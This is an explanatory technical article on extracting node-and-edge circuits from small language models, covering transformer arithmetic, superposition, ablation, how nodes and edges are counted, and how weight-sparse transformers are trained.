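# Extracting node-and-edge circuits from small language models

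## Transformers, circuits and ablation: what a reader needs first

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the arithmetic inside it. One of its main tools is the circuit. A language model is a large graph of small calculations, and a circuit is a part of that graph which researchers propose as responsible for one behaviour, such as closing a bracket or choosing the right name in a sentence. The nodes of a circuit are places in the model where a value appears, and its edges are the connections through which one value affects another. The size of a node varies greatly between studies. In the first circuits for language models, each node was a whole block of the network containing thousands or millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues,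 2025) describes circuits at the level of single neurons and single weights, in small models where almost every weight was forced to zero.

### What a transformer computes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After `name = "Ada`, a good model of Python code puts most of the probability on a closing double quote. The transformer, the dominant design for such models, first computes a score called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all, which makes the results positive and add up to one.

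Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers specific to that token. The list passes through a series of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. In a two-layer model the stream at one token ends up as

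h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where e is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the two attention layers, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the two MLP layers. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Because the stream is a sum, a value that an early layer writes stays there for a much later layer to read, unless something in between cancels it. Two parts of the model can therefore have a direct connection even when many layers lie between them. One coordinate of the stream is a residual channel.

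An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one token position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every residual channel by a weight, sums the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total to get its activation. ReLU, a common choice, changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a neuron might have weight 1 on one channel, weight −1 on another, zero elsewhere, and no bias. If the first channel holds 2 and the second holds 0.5, the activation is 1.5. If the values are swapped, the total is −1.5, so the activation is 0. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a second list of weights, one per channel, and adds the results to the residual stream.

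Attention heads move information between tokens, which MLP neurons cannot do. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. From the residual stream at every token, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including it, scales the results, and applies softmax to get attention weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights and writes the result into the stream through output weights. For example, if there are only two tokens and their scaled scores are 2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If one coordinate of the value vector is 1 at the first token and −1 at the second, the weighted average on that coordinate is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Because queries and keys determine where information comes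 from and values determine what it is, a researcher can study the two separately.

### Scoring a prediction

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how well a model predicts, and lower values are better. For a single prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Using the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. A probability of 0.86 on the correct token gives −ln 0.86, or 0.15 nats. A probability of 1 gives 0, and an even split between the correct token and one other gives 0.69.

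Researchers report the average loss over many predictions. An average of 0.15 nats, the level Gao and colleagues usually require of a circuit, means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is 86%. Confident mistakes raise the average sharply. A single prediction that gives the correct token a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats, about as much as thirty predictions at 86% combined. Training a language model means adjusting its weights to lower the average loss across a large body of text. Circuit researchers apply the same formula to a small set of examples that all involve one behaviour.

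### Why single neurons are hard to read

In dense models, where nearly all weights are nonzero, trying to understand the model by noting which inputs activate each neuron mostly fails. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an accurate label for it would have to list them all.

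According to the best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

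Interference between features does more harm the more often they are active together. Suppose five features have directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along a neighbour's direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though the neighbour is inactive. The readings along the other two directions are negative, so ReLU removes them. A small negative bias can remove the 0.31 as well. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at strength 1, its reading is about 0.62, and a bias large enough to suppress that would also suppress much of the real signal. Elhage and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network is noisily simulating a much larger, sparser one in which each feature would have its own neuron.

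Researchers often observe polysemantic neurons, but it is less certain that superposition causes them in large language models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this explanation as a hypothesis and cite earlier work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. Some of the apparent mixing may also come from how researchers measure it. Standard metrics count a neuron as polysemantic if it fires for both the financial and the river sense of "bank", but the neuron may simply encode the written word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes most of the sharing it examined to word form and only a small remainder to superposition.

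There is little reason to expect a single residual channel in a dense model to mean anything, because nothing distinguishes it from any other direction in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions. Individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

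### Switching parts off

A neuron with a clear pattern of activity may still have no influence on the behaviour in question. Researchers test for influence using ablation. They replace the activation of part of the model with a fixed value that carries no information about the input, run the model again, and check whether its predictions change.

A toy model with three parts has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Half of the test strings open with a double quote and half with a single one. Part A outputs 1 for a double opening quote and 0 for a single one. Part B copies A's output to the end of the string. Part C outputs 1 if the line is indented. The final step predicts a double quote if B's output is 1 and a single quote otherwise. If the double-quoted test strings happen to be the only ones on indented lines, C's output matches the right answer every time, just as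 A's does, so their activations on these examples can't distinguish them. Ablation can, as the middle column below shows. The last column describes a variant in which C is a second copy of B, and the final step predicts a double quote if either B or C outputs 1.

| Parts fixed at 0 | Correct, C reports the indent | Correct, C duplicates B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 100% |
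| C | 100% | 100% |
| B and C | 50% | 50% |

In the first version, removing A or B reduces the model to guessing, while A and B without C do the task perfectly. This supports the causal claim that, on these examples, A and B are each necessary and together sufficient. In the second version, B and C each appear unnecessary when removed alone, because the other compensates for the loss. Someone who stops after finding that A and B do the task has a working circuit that omits part of what the model does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for two parallel circuits whose results are combined by an OR operation.

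The choice of fixed value also affects the result. In the toy model, 0 is the code for "single quote", so the damaged model always errs in the same direction. Many studies use the part's average activation instead. Removing anything from a network may do some harm, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each circuit with a random set of other parts, equal in number and of the same types. In the small model of *Sparse Transformer* (2026), ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of the correct token at 99.8% of its former value, whereas ablating a 20-neuron circuit cut it to a fifth or less for 11 of the 16 prompts in the study.

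### Circuits between whole heads and layers

The first circuits in transformers had attention heads as their nodes. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and found heads that they named induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability of that token coming next. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A head in the first layer writes information about the previous token into each token's stream. The induction head uses this information to compute its keys, so its query for the current token matches the key at the position just after the earlier occurrence.

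Wang and colleagues applied the approach to a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The task was to finish sentences of one pattern. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In outline, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this on to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. With every other head ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin between the right name and the wrong one. The problem seen in the toy model also appeared here. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name, the margin fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying.

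This map of which heads matter was a considerable achievement, but each node on it is a large component. A head in GPT-2 small contains about 197,000 weights and an MLP layer about 4.7 million. Saying that a head "copies names" doesn't specify which of its weights do the copying or what else the head does on other text. Wang and colleagues could not explain how the heads that steer attention away from "John" find the right token to attend to. They also did not analyze the inside of the MLPs, although ablating all of them after the first layer made the task impossible. The 2021 study had left out MLPs altogether, but noted that they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and that the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons.

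Circuits with coarse nodes are also less specific to a task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks from dense models with two to four billion parameters. When the nodes were heads and whole MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With single MLP neurons as nodes, the gap was 29.4 points. A second extraction method gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. So the coarse circuits were made up of parts that the models need for nearly everything. The neuron circuits, however, did not give a stable description of each task. A median of only 4% of the neurons found for a single example belonged to the set that recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 89% of the nodes in the coarse circuits.

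### Why the models are small

A small model lets a researcher inspect the whole graph, including the parts that turn out not to matter. In their 2021 study, Elhage and colleagues began with very simple transformers because modern language models are so large and complex, and they hoped to find patterns that would carry over to bigger models. But their one-layer models show that even a small model can be hard to understand. They could rewrite such a model as tables showing how each token affects the prediction of every other token. These tables fully described the algorithm, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table had some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

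Researchers can also train a small model specifically to make it easier to interpret. If a dense network approximates a larger, sparser one, it makes sense to try training the sparse one directly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models in which each neuron has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. The zero weights also distinguish the individual channels of the residual stream, because rotating the stream would make those weights nonzero. In one of these models, Gao and colleagues could draw the complete circuit for closing a string, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, in a single diagram. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, unlike those in dense models.

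Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. For now, this limits the method to small models and simple tasks. They think it plausible that the same circuit patterns recur in sparse and dense transformers of all sizes, but their evidence for this is preliminary.

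## What counts as a node and what counts as an edge

The size of a circuit means little without knowing what the researchers counted. Wang and colleagues count an attention head in GPT-2 small as one node, but it would be 192 nodes if they counted each of its query, key and value channels separately.

Gao and colleagues divide a model as finely as its weight matrices allow. Their nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, residual reads and residual writes. Each node takes one value at every token. An attention channel is one coordinate of a head's query, key or value vector. A residual read is the value a layer receives from one residual channel after normalisation. A residual write is the amount a layer adds to one residual channel. Each nonzero entry in a weight matrix is an edge between two nodes.

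Reads and writes are separate nodes because every layer shares the same residual stream. Separating them identifies which layer wrote a value to a channel and which layer used it. With eight layers, the usual depth in the study, a single residual channel accounts for 32 nodes, because each of the eight attention layers and eight MLP layers has one read node and one write node for that channel.

### Nodes as rows and columns

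In an MLP layer, the total that neuron j computes before its nonlinear function is

tⱼ = x₁W₁ⱼ + x₂W₂ⱼ + … + bⱼ

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the residual reads, W is the layer's input matrix and bⱼ is the bias. Row i of W holds all the weights that leave read i, and column j holds all the weights that arrive at neuron j. The single entry Wᵢⱼ is the edge from read i to neuron j. (Some software stores the matrix the other way round, which swaps rows and columns.) The neuron's node is its activation after GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A second matrix, the output matrix, carries these activations to the residual writes.

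| Node | Where its value appears | Its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Residual read (MLP) | After normalisation, before the neurons | A row of the input matrix |
| Neuron | After GELU | A column of the input matrix and a row of the output matrix |
| Residual write (MLP) | Just before the layer adds it to the stream | A column of the output matrix |
| Residual read (attention) | After normalisation, before the heads | A row of the query, key and value matrices |
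| Query or key channel | Before the head compares tokens | A column of the query or key matrix |
| Value channel | Before the head averages over tokens | A column of the value matrix and a row of the output matrix |
| Residual write (attention) | Just before the layer adds it to the stream | A column of the output matrix |

Some influences inside the model have no edge. A bias doesn't connect two nodes, so it isn't counted as an edge. Normalisation divides every channel by the root mean square of the whole stream, so a large value on one channel shrinks the values read from all the others. The models also keep only the largest values at each set of nodes, usually a quarter of them, and set the rest to zero. Whether a node is active can therefore depend on other nodes in its set, even though no weight connects them.

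### Counting by hand

The smallest MLP circuit is one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel. It has 3 nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and 2 edges. If the neuron reads a second channel, the circuit has 4 nodes and 3 edges. A neuron that reads from and writes to the same single channel still has 3 nodes and 2 edges, because the read and the write are different nodes.

A minimal attention circuit has 7 nodes: one query channel, one key channel, one value channel, a residual read for each, and one residual write. Three of its 4 edges run from the reads to the query, key and value, and the fourth runs from the value to the write. The query and key have no outgoing weights. Instead, the head multiplies them, and the product helps determine how much of each token's value the head takes.

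Suppose the head attends to two tokens, an opening quote and the current token. The query at the current token is 6, and the key is 2 at the quote and 0 at the current token. With 16 channels per head, the usual number in these models, the head divides each query-key product by √16 = 4, so the scores are 3 and 0. Softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.95 and 0.05. If the value is 1 at the quote and 0 at the current token, the weighted average of the values is 0.95, and with an output weight of 2 the head writes 1.9. Halving the query lowers this to about 1.64. With a query of 0, the head weights both tokens equally and writes 1.0, whatever the keys are.

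An MLP neuron adds up its weighted inputs before applying its nonlinear function, so raising one input by 1 changes the total by the weight on that edge, regardless of the other inputs. An attention head multiplies activations together, queries by keys and then attention weights by values, so a list of edges is not enough to work out what it does. One also has to know which nodes are queries, keys and values.

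The same rules give the 12 nodes and 9 edges of the string-closing circuit. OpenAI's plain-language description lists nine parts: five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel. The labels in Gao and colleagues' diagram show how nine parts become 12 nodes:

- The MLP in the first layer reads channels 205 and 207, which gives 2 nodes.
- Its two neurons are 2 more.
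- It writes to channels 460 and 985, and a later attention layer reads both, which gives 4 nodes for two channels.
- One head in that layer contributes a query, a key and a value, or 3 nodes.
- The head writes to channel 83, the last node.

Six of the edges are in the MLP, where each neuron reads one channel and writes to two. The other three run from channel 985 to the key, from channel 460 to the value, and from the value to channel 83. The query has no incoming edge because it is effectively constant in this circuit. There is also no edge between the MLP's write to channel 460 and the attention layer's read of it, because the residual stream carries the activation forward without a weight. Gao and colleagues later judged that a query and its matching key should have shared one keep-or-delete decision. Counting the pair as one node would bring the number of nodes to 11.

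A node with no incoming edges acts as a constant, and deleting nodes can leave a head without a working query or key. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication using models trained on simple stories, describes a circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" that contains value nodes but no query or key nodes. The replication sets deleted nodes to zero, so every attention score in that head is zero and the head averages evenly over all the tokens.

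### How many edges a neuron has

In a dense model whose residual stream has 2,048 channels, each neuron has 2,048 incoming and 2,048 outgoing weights, or 4,096 edges. If 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, a neuron has about 41 edges on average, which fits OpenAI's figure of a few dozen connections per neuron. The code model examined in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* has roughly this sparsity. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron of this size would average 4.1 edges, about two in and two out.

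To reduce the number of neurons that never activate, Gao and colleagues also don't zero a weight during training if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values. If this minimum applies to incoming and outgoing weights together, an average of 4.1 means very few neurons can have many connections. But the two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel in the string-closing circuit have 41 edges in all, about ten each. The circuit uses 9 of them.

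Sparsity reduces the number of routes between neurons even more. A neuron can affect a neuron in a later layer by writing to a channel that the later one reads. In the dense model, each such pair has 2,048 routes, one per channel. If 1 weight in 1,000 were nonzero and the positions were random, the expected number of routes per pair would be 2,048 × (1/1,000)², or about 0.002. The nonzero weights in a trained model are not randomly placed, but the calculation shows why a person might trace connections by hand in the sparse model and not in the dense one.

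The whole graph is still large. With GPT-2's proportions, where an MLP layer has four neurons per residual channel, eight layers of this width have about 180,000 nodes and 400 million weights. Keeping 1 weight in 1,000 leaves about 400,000 edges to search.

Gao and colleagues' search deletes nodes rather than individual weights because this is computationally simpler. Every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes stays in the circuit, even if it contributes nothing to the task. Dense circuits therefore look especially large when size is measured in edges. Ten reads, ten neurons and ten writes make 30 nodes in any model, but in a dense model 200 edges connect them. Gao and colleagues report size in edges and the replication reports it in nodes, so their figures are not directly comparable.

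### What an edge means in other graphs

Most work on dense models uses a coarser graph. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the usual 158-node graph for GPT-2 small, made up of 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers, the token input and the final logits. An edge means that the output of one component is part of the input to a later one. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each has an edge to every later component.

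The architecture determines the number of edges. Each earlier layer supplies 13 outputs (12 heads and an MLP), and the token embedding supplies one more. A head with n layers before it therefore has 1 + 13n sources, each with separate edges to the head's query, key and value. Over all 12 layers, the heads receive 31,320 edges. The MLP layers, which also take input from the heads in their own layer, receive 1,014, and the logits receive 157. The total is 32,491, the figure in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). If each head had one input instead of three, the same model would have 11,611 edges.

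An edge between two heads in this graph runs through all 768 channels of GPT-2 small's residual stream and depends on two matrices with about 49,000 weights each, so researchers can't remove it by setting one weight to zero. Khadka removes an edge by giving the later component the earlier one's output from a corrupted prompt, a version altered so that the right answer changes. Other components still receive the original output. This method can cut one head's influence on another head's query while keeping its influence on that head's value, which deleting a whole head can't do. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) defines edges similarly and uses gradient descent to learn which ones to keep.

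Khadka calls the level of detail a modelling choice, and a single graph can also mix levels. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) learns which nodes to keep, from whole blocks down to individual neurons, in a single search.

Other graphs replace the model's own parts with learned features. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and each feature becomes a node. The approximation leaves an error that may matter to the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this error as a node in its feature circuits when its score is high enough, so part of such a circuit may have no interpretation. Gao and colleagues object that feature circuits may reflect the chosen features as well as the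 model's own mechanisms. They add that those of Marks and colleagues needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. A graph of the model's own neurons and weights has no reconstruction error, but in a dense model it has far too many edges to read.

In many graphs of features or neurons, each edge is a measured influence of one node on another. Arora and colleagues score an edge between two neurons by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the rate at which the later neuron changes in response. Suppose the earlier neuron has activation 2 and writes to one channel with weight 0.5, and the later neuron reads that channel with weight 3. Ignoring normalisation, the earlier neuron adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the later neuron's total input. On a prompt where the earlier neuron's activation is 0, the score is 0 and the edge disappears. In Gao and colleagues'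 graph, the same connection is two edges, with weights 0.5 and 3, that are present on every prompt.

An influence score also depends on what the calculation holds constant. Arora and colleagues treat attention weights as fixed, so an edge can show how much of a value reached a token through a head, but not why the head attended to the position the value came from. Their calculation can include or exclude influence that passes through neurons in the layers between, and the two versions give different scores for the same pair. A weight is the same whatever the method of measurement, but it doesn't measure how much the connection matters, because a large weight on a channel that is always near zero has almost no effect.

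The choice of scoring method can change the selected nodes considerably. Li and Subramani ran two methods on the same tasks and models, then divided the number of nodes found in both circuits by the number found in either. The result was 0.23 for heads and MLP layers and 0.16 for neurons, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Circuits for two different tasks from the same method overlapped more, at 0.56. Gao and colleagues' circuits also depend on a search to choose the nodes, but the weights between those nodes come directly from the model.

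### One circuit for a task or one graph for each prompt

How finely to divide a model and how many inputs one circuit should cover are separate decisions. Gao and colleagues make one keep-or-delete decision for each node and apply it to every prompt and token position. They call their circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". In Arora and colleagues' graphs, the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, and both nodes and edges may change with the prompt.

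Whether a circuit covers one prompt or many is a separate choice from whether its nodes have fixed positions. For sentences that test subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues average scores over 300 pairs of training sentences and select one circuit, even though each node has a fixed position. This works when a template puts the corresponding words in the same positions. For questions about state capitals, they trace a new graph for each question.

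The string-closing task shows how the counts differ. One neuron in the circuit detects double quotes and the other detects single quotes. The single-quote neuron contributes little on a double-quoted string, so a graph for that prompt could omit it, whereas the circuit for the whole task needs both. But each of the 12 nodes takes a value at every token, so the circuit contains 120 values on a ten-token prompt. A graph with separate nodes for each position could show that the quote detectors matter only at the opening quote.

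A circuit for a whole task supports the claim that its parts, with everything else ablated, do the task well on average for one kind of prompt. One can test this claim on new prompts of the same kind. The circuit does not show which parts mattered on any one prompt, and the average can hide failures. If nine prompts in ten have a loss of 0.05 nats and the tenth has a loss of 1.05, the average is 0.15, Gao and colleagues' usual target, but the correct token has a probability of only 35% on the tenth prompt. The circuit also does not show what a part does in other text, since one weight can take part in many circuits.

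A graph for a single prompt can support a claim about which parts of the model contributed to that output. This makes it the natural choice for investigating one surprising answer. The model may process other prompts differently, so a general claim requires comparing many such graphs.

Li and Subramani made that comparison by extracting a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, using the top 10% of nodes. Few neurons appeared in even half of the examples' circuits. When they required a neuron to appear in 85%, the shared neurons made up almost none of a typical neuron circuit. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the shared part still averaged 61% with one of the scoring methods. Dense models may use different neurons for different examples of a task, but noisy scores could produce the same pattern, and this is hard to rule out because the scoring methods agree only weakly.

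## Training a small model whose weights are mostly zero

Gao and colleagues make the graph small enough to trace by training a new model with very few connections. The design is close to GPT-2, usually with eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. The main change is a limit on L0, the number of nonzero weights, which covers the token embeddings and biases as well as the matrices inside the layers. Widening the model under the same limit adds places where a connection could go without increasing the number of connections.

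### Why few weights should mean few nodes per concept

Suppose one neuron detects a double quote and three later neurons use that information. If the detector writes to a single residual channel, the model needs four weights, one to write and three to read. If the detector writes to five channels and the later neurons read all five, the model needs 20. A dense model has the extra 16 weights anyway, but a model with a fixed L0 has to take them from some other computation. Using two neurons for a job that one could do wastes weights in the same way. Gao and colleagues argue that this constraint discourages a model from spreading a concept over many channels or neurons.

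Several concepts can also share one node. Extra width should make this less common, because an additional channel doesn't count toward the limit on nonzero weights until something connects to it. On the harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still find concepts spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that their models are still too narrow, with thousands of channels where sparse autoencoders can have millions of features.

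Most pairs of nodes in a weight-sparse model have a weight of exactly zero between them, which also rules out a kind of false connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that overlapping features create unwanted effective weights between them. For example, a tiny network that stores five features as the corners of a pentagon needs only five connections to pass each feature through to its own output. But the table of effective weights from five features to five outputs has 25 entries and no zeros. Five entries are 1, ten are cos 72° (0.31) and ten are cos 144° (−0.81). The 20 entries that aren't 1 are interference weights, which affect the output but don't help the model. Discarding small weights doesn't reliably remove the interference, because the real and interfering weights in language models seem to overlap in size.

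*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post from the same project, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally.
- Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features.
- Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. It implies circuit sparsity if one treats the model's neurons and residual channels as the features.

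A sparse autoencoder produces features that are rarely active, but the connections between one layer's features and the next layer's can still be dense. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its blocks on each token, but it is not weight-sparse because nearly all its weights are nonzero. The post describes weight sparsity as a very straightforward way to ensure that the interactions are sparse, and the need to train a special model as a tolerable downside.

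### The training procedure

As in ordinary training, each step starts with AdamW, a standard optimizer, updating every weight using running averages of its gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with that weight). The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries.

For example, suppose a matrix has five weights, of which at most two can be nonzero, and their current values are 0.50, 0.03, 0, 0 and 0. An update changes them to 0.50, 0.02, 0.04, 0 and −0.01. The third weight is now larger than the second, so the step keeps the first and third and sets the rest to zero, leaving 0.50, 0, 0.04, 0 and 0. The set of nonzero weights can keep changing in this way throughout training. But a weight that is set to zero starts from zero at the next step, so it can become nonzero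 only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept.

Gao and colleagues found that starting with a dense model and gradually reducing the fraction of nonzero weights helps substantially. They usually lower this fraction linearly over the first half of training, but over the first 80% for their largest, sparsest models. On the usual schedule, if the target is 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, half the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training, and a tenth at the 45% mark.

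The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, has to rise as the model becomes sparser. Gao and colleagues multiply an ordinary schedule, with a short warm-up and a long decay, by 1/√L0. Going from fully dense to 1 weight in 1,000 raises this factor by √1,000, or about 32. Most of the rise comes at the end of the tightening, and at the 45% mark the factor has only about tripled. Without this adjustment, the gradual tightening brought no benefit. They also cap the size of the gradients, which they found essential for stable training.

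Requiring every neuron and attention channel to keep at least four nonzero weights makes the loss worse, and its effect on interpretability is unclear. Gao and colleagues suspect that this rule keeps some irrelevant neurons alive, and they are not sure they would use it again. They also found a bug that made the embeddings and biases go abruptly from dense to sparse in the middle of training. They left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse.

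An alternative to keeping the largest weights is to add a smooth estimate of L0, the number of nonzero weights, to the loss and let gradient descent reduce it. On a toy language task, this gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity than keeping the largest weights did.

The procedure also works outside OpenAI's code and data. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* used it to train two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple English stories. The sparse models had 1,024 to 4,096 residual channels, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero. Lowering the nonzero fraction exponentially instead of linearly slightly improved the loss. Halfway through a schedule that ends at 1 in 500, a linear decrease leaves half the weights nonzero, while an exponential one leaves only 4.5%.

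Gao and colleagues often changed the settings between experiments. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes released with the code, the string-closing circuit comes from an older model with 118 million weights, counting the zeros. Its training method handled several L0 values at once. The other two circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand come from a model with 475 million weights.

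### Choices that make the nodes easier to read

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of all the channels before rescaling. If four channels hold 0, 0, 0 and 4, the average is 1, so subtracting it leaves −1, −1, −1 and 3. A channel that no layer has written to now appears to carry a signal, and that signal changes whenever any other channel does. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. Here that is 2, so the channels become 0, 0, 0 and 2. Zero remains zero, so it can mean that a concept is absent. RMSNorm also has a learned scale for each channel, which the researchers can multiply into the next weight matrix without making any zero weight nonzero.

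Keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at each set of nodes adds mild activation sparsity. A researcher has fewer cases to explain when a node is inactive on most tokens. Gao and colleagues found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helps, but that too much worsens the trade-off between ability and circuit size. Weight sparsity alone also makes activations somewhat sparser, because residual stream activity is more concentrated in a few large values in models with sparser weights.

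The attention heads are small, with 16 channels for each query, key or value, compared with 64 in GPT-2 small. At a width of 2,048, this allows 128 heads per layer. All the value channels in a head share its attention pattern, so a smaller head moves fewer kinds of information together. Gao and colleagues accept slower computation in exchange for heads that are more likely to have a single meaning, though they report only anecdotal evidence for this benefit.

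Some of the models have attention sinks. Normally a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head has to average over some tokens even when none of them is relevant. A sink is an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax, which takes a share of the attention and contributes no value. Suppose two tokens both score 0 and the sink scores 3. Each token gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1 + e³), or about 0.05, and the head writes almost nothing. If one token's score rises to 6, its weight becomes 0.95. The head can therefore stay off until a token matches. Sinks gave cleaner attention circuits with little effect on the loss.

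The model's bigram table is deliberately dense, with an entry for every pair of tokens. The model adds the entries for the latest token directly to the final logits. For example, a single, easily interpreted entry can record that `self` often precedes a dot in Python, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise it. The vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens, which keeps the table to 4.2 million entries. That is still about ten times the number of nonzero weights in the sparse part of a usual-sized model where 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. L0 alone therefore understates how much such a model can store.

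Most of the models receive no explicit information about token positions, which made little difference to the loss. Some earlier models stored the position in extra channels that layers could read but not change. These channels gave sparser activation patterns inside the attention heads.

The training text is Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base models. It consists of 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to the full variety of Python. Gao and colleagues hoped that the simple part would let interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but they did not test what happens without it. More training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it was not always better for their purpose.

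### Why scattered zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues' figure of 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense model is so high largely because graphics processors (GPUs) still multiply by the zero weights. A GPU does most of its arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 in size. A block of that size holds 32,768 weights. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are random, each block has about 33 nonzero weights, so there are almost no empty blocks for the GPU to skip. A sparse model with 400 million weights therefore takes about as much compute to run as a dense one of the same size, even if only 400,000 of its weights are nonzero.

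The GPU's ordinary cores can skip individual zeros, but on Nvidia's H100 they perform only about 60 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. Counting only the arithmetic, the ordinary cores would be faster if fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. But fetching scattered numbers from memory takes extra time, and Gao and colleagues report that the ordinary cores are faster only below 1%. Tensor Cores can also skip zeros if every group of four weights contains at least two, but this at most doubles their speed.

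Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. For each weight matrix, a training step performs three large multiplications: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass gradients back to its input, and one to compute the gradients of the weights. Only the first two use the sparse matrix. The third produces a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, and the procedure needs these gradients to determine which weights should become nonzero. Since the three multiplications are about equal in size, this part of training would be at most three times as fast even if the first two took no time. AdamW's running averages are also dense, and Gao and colleagues found that discarding most of them noticeably harmed training.

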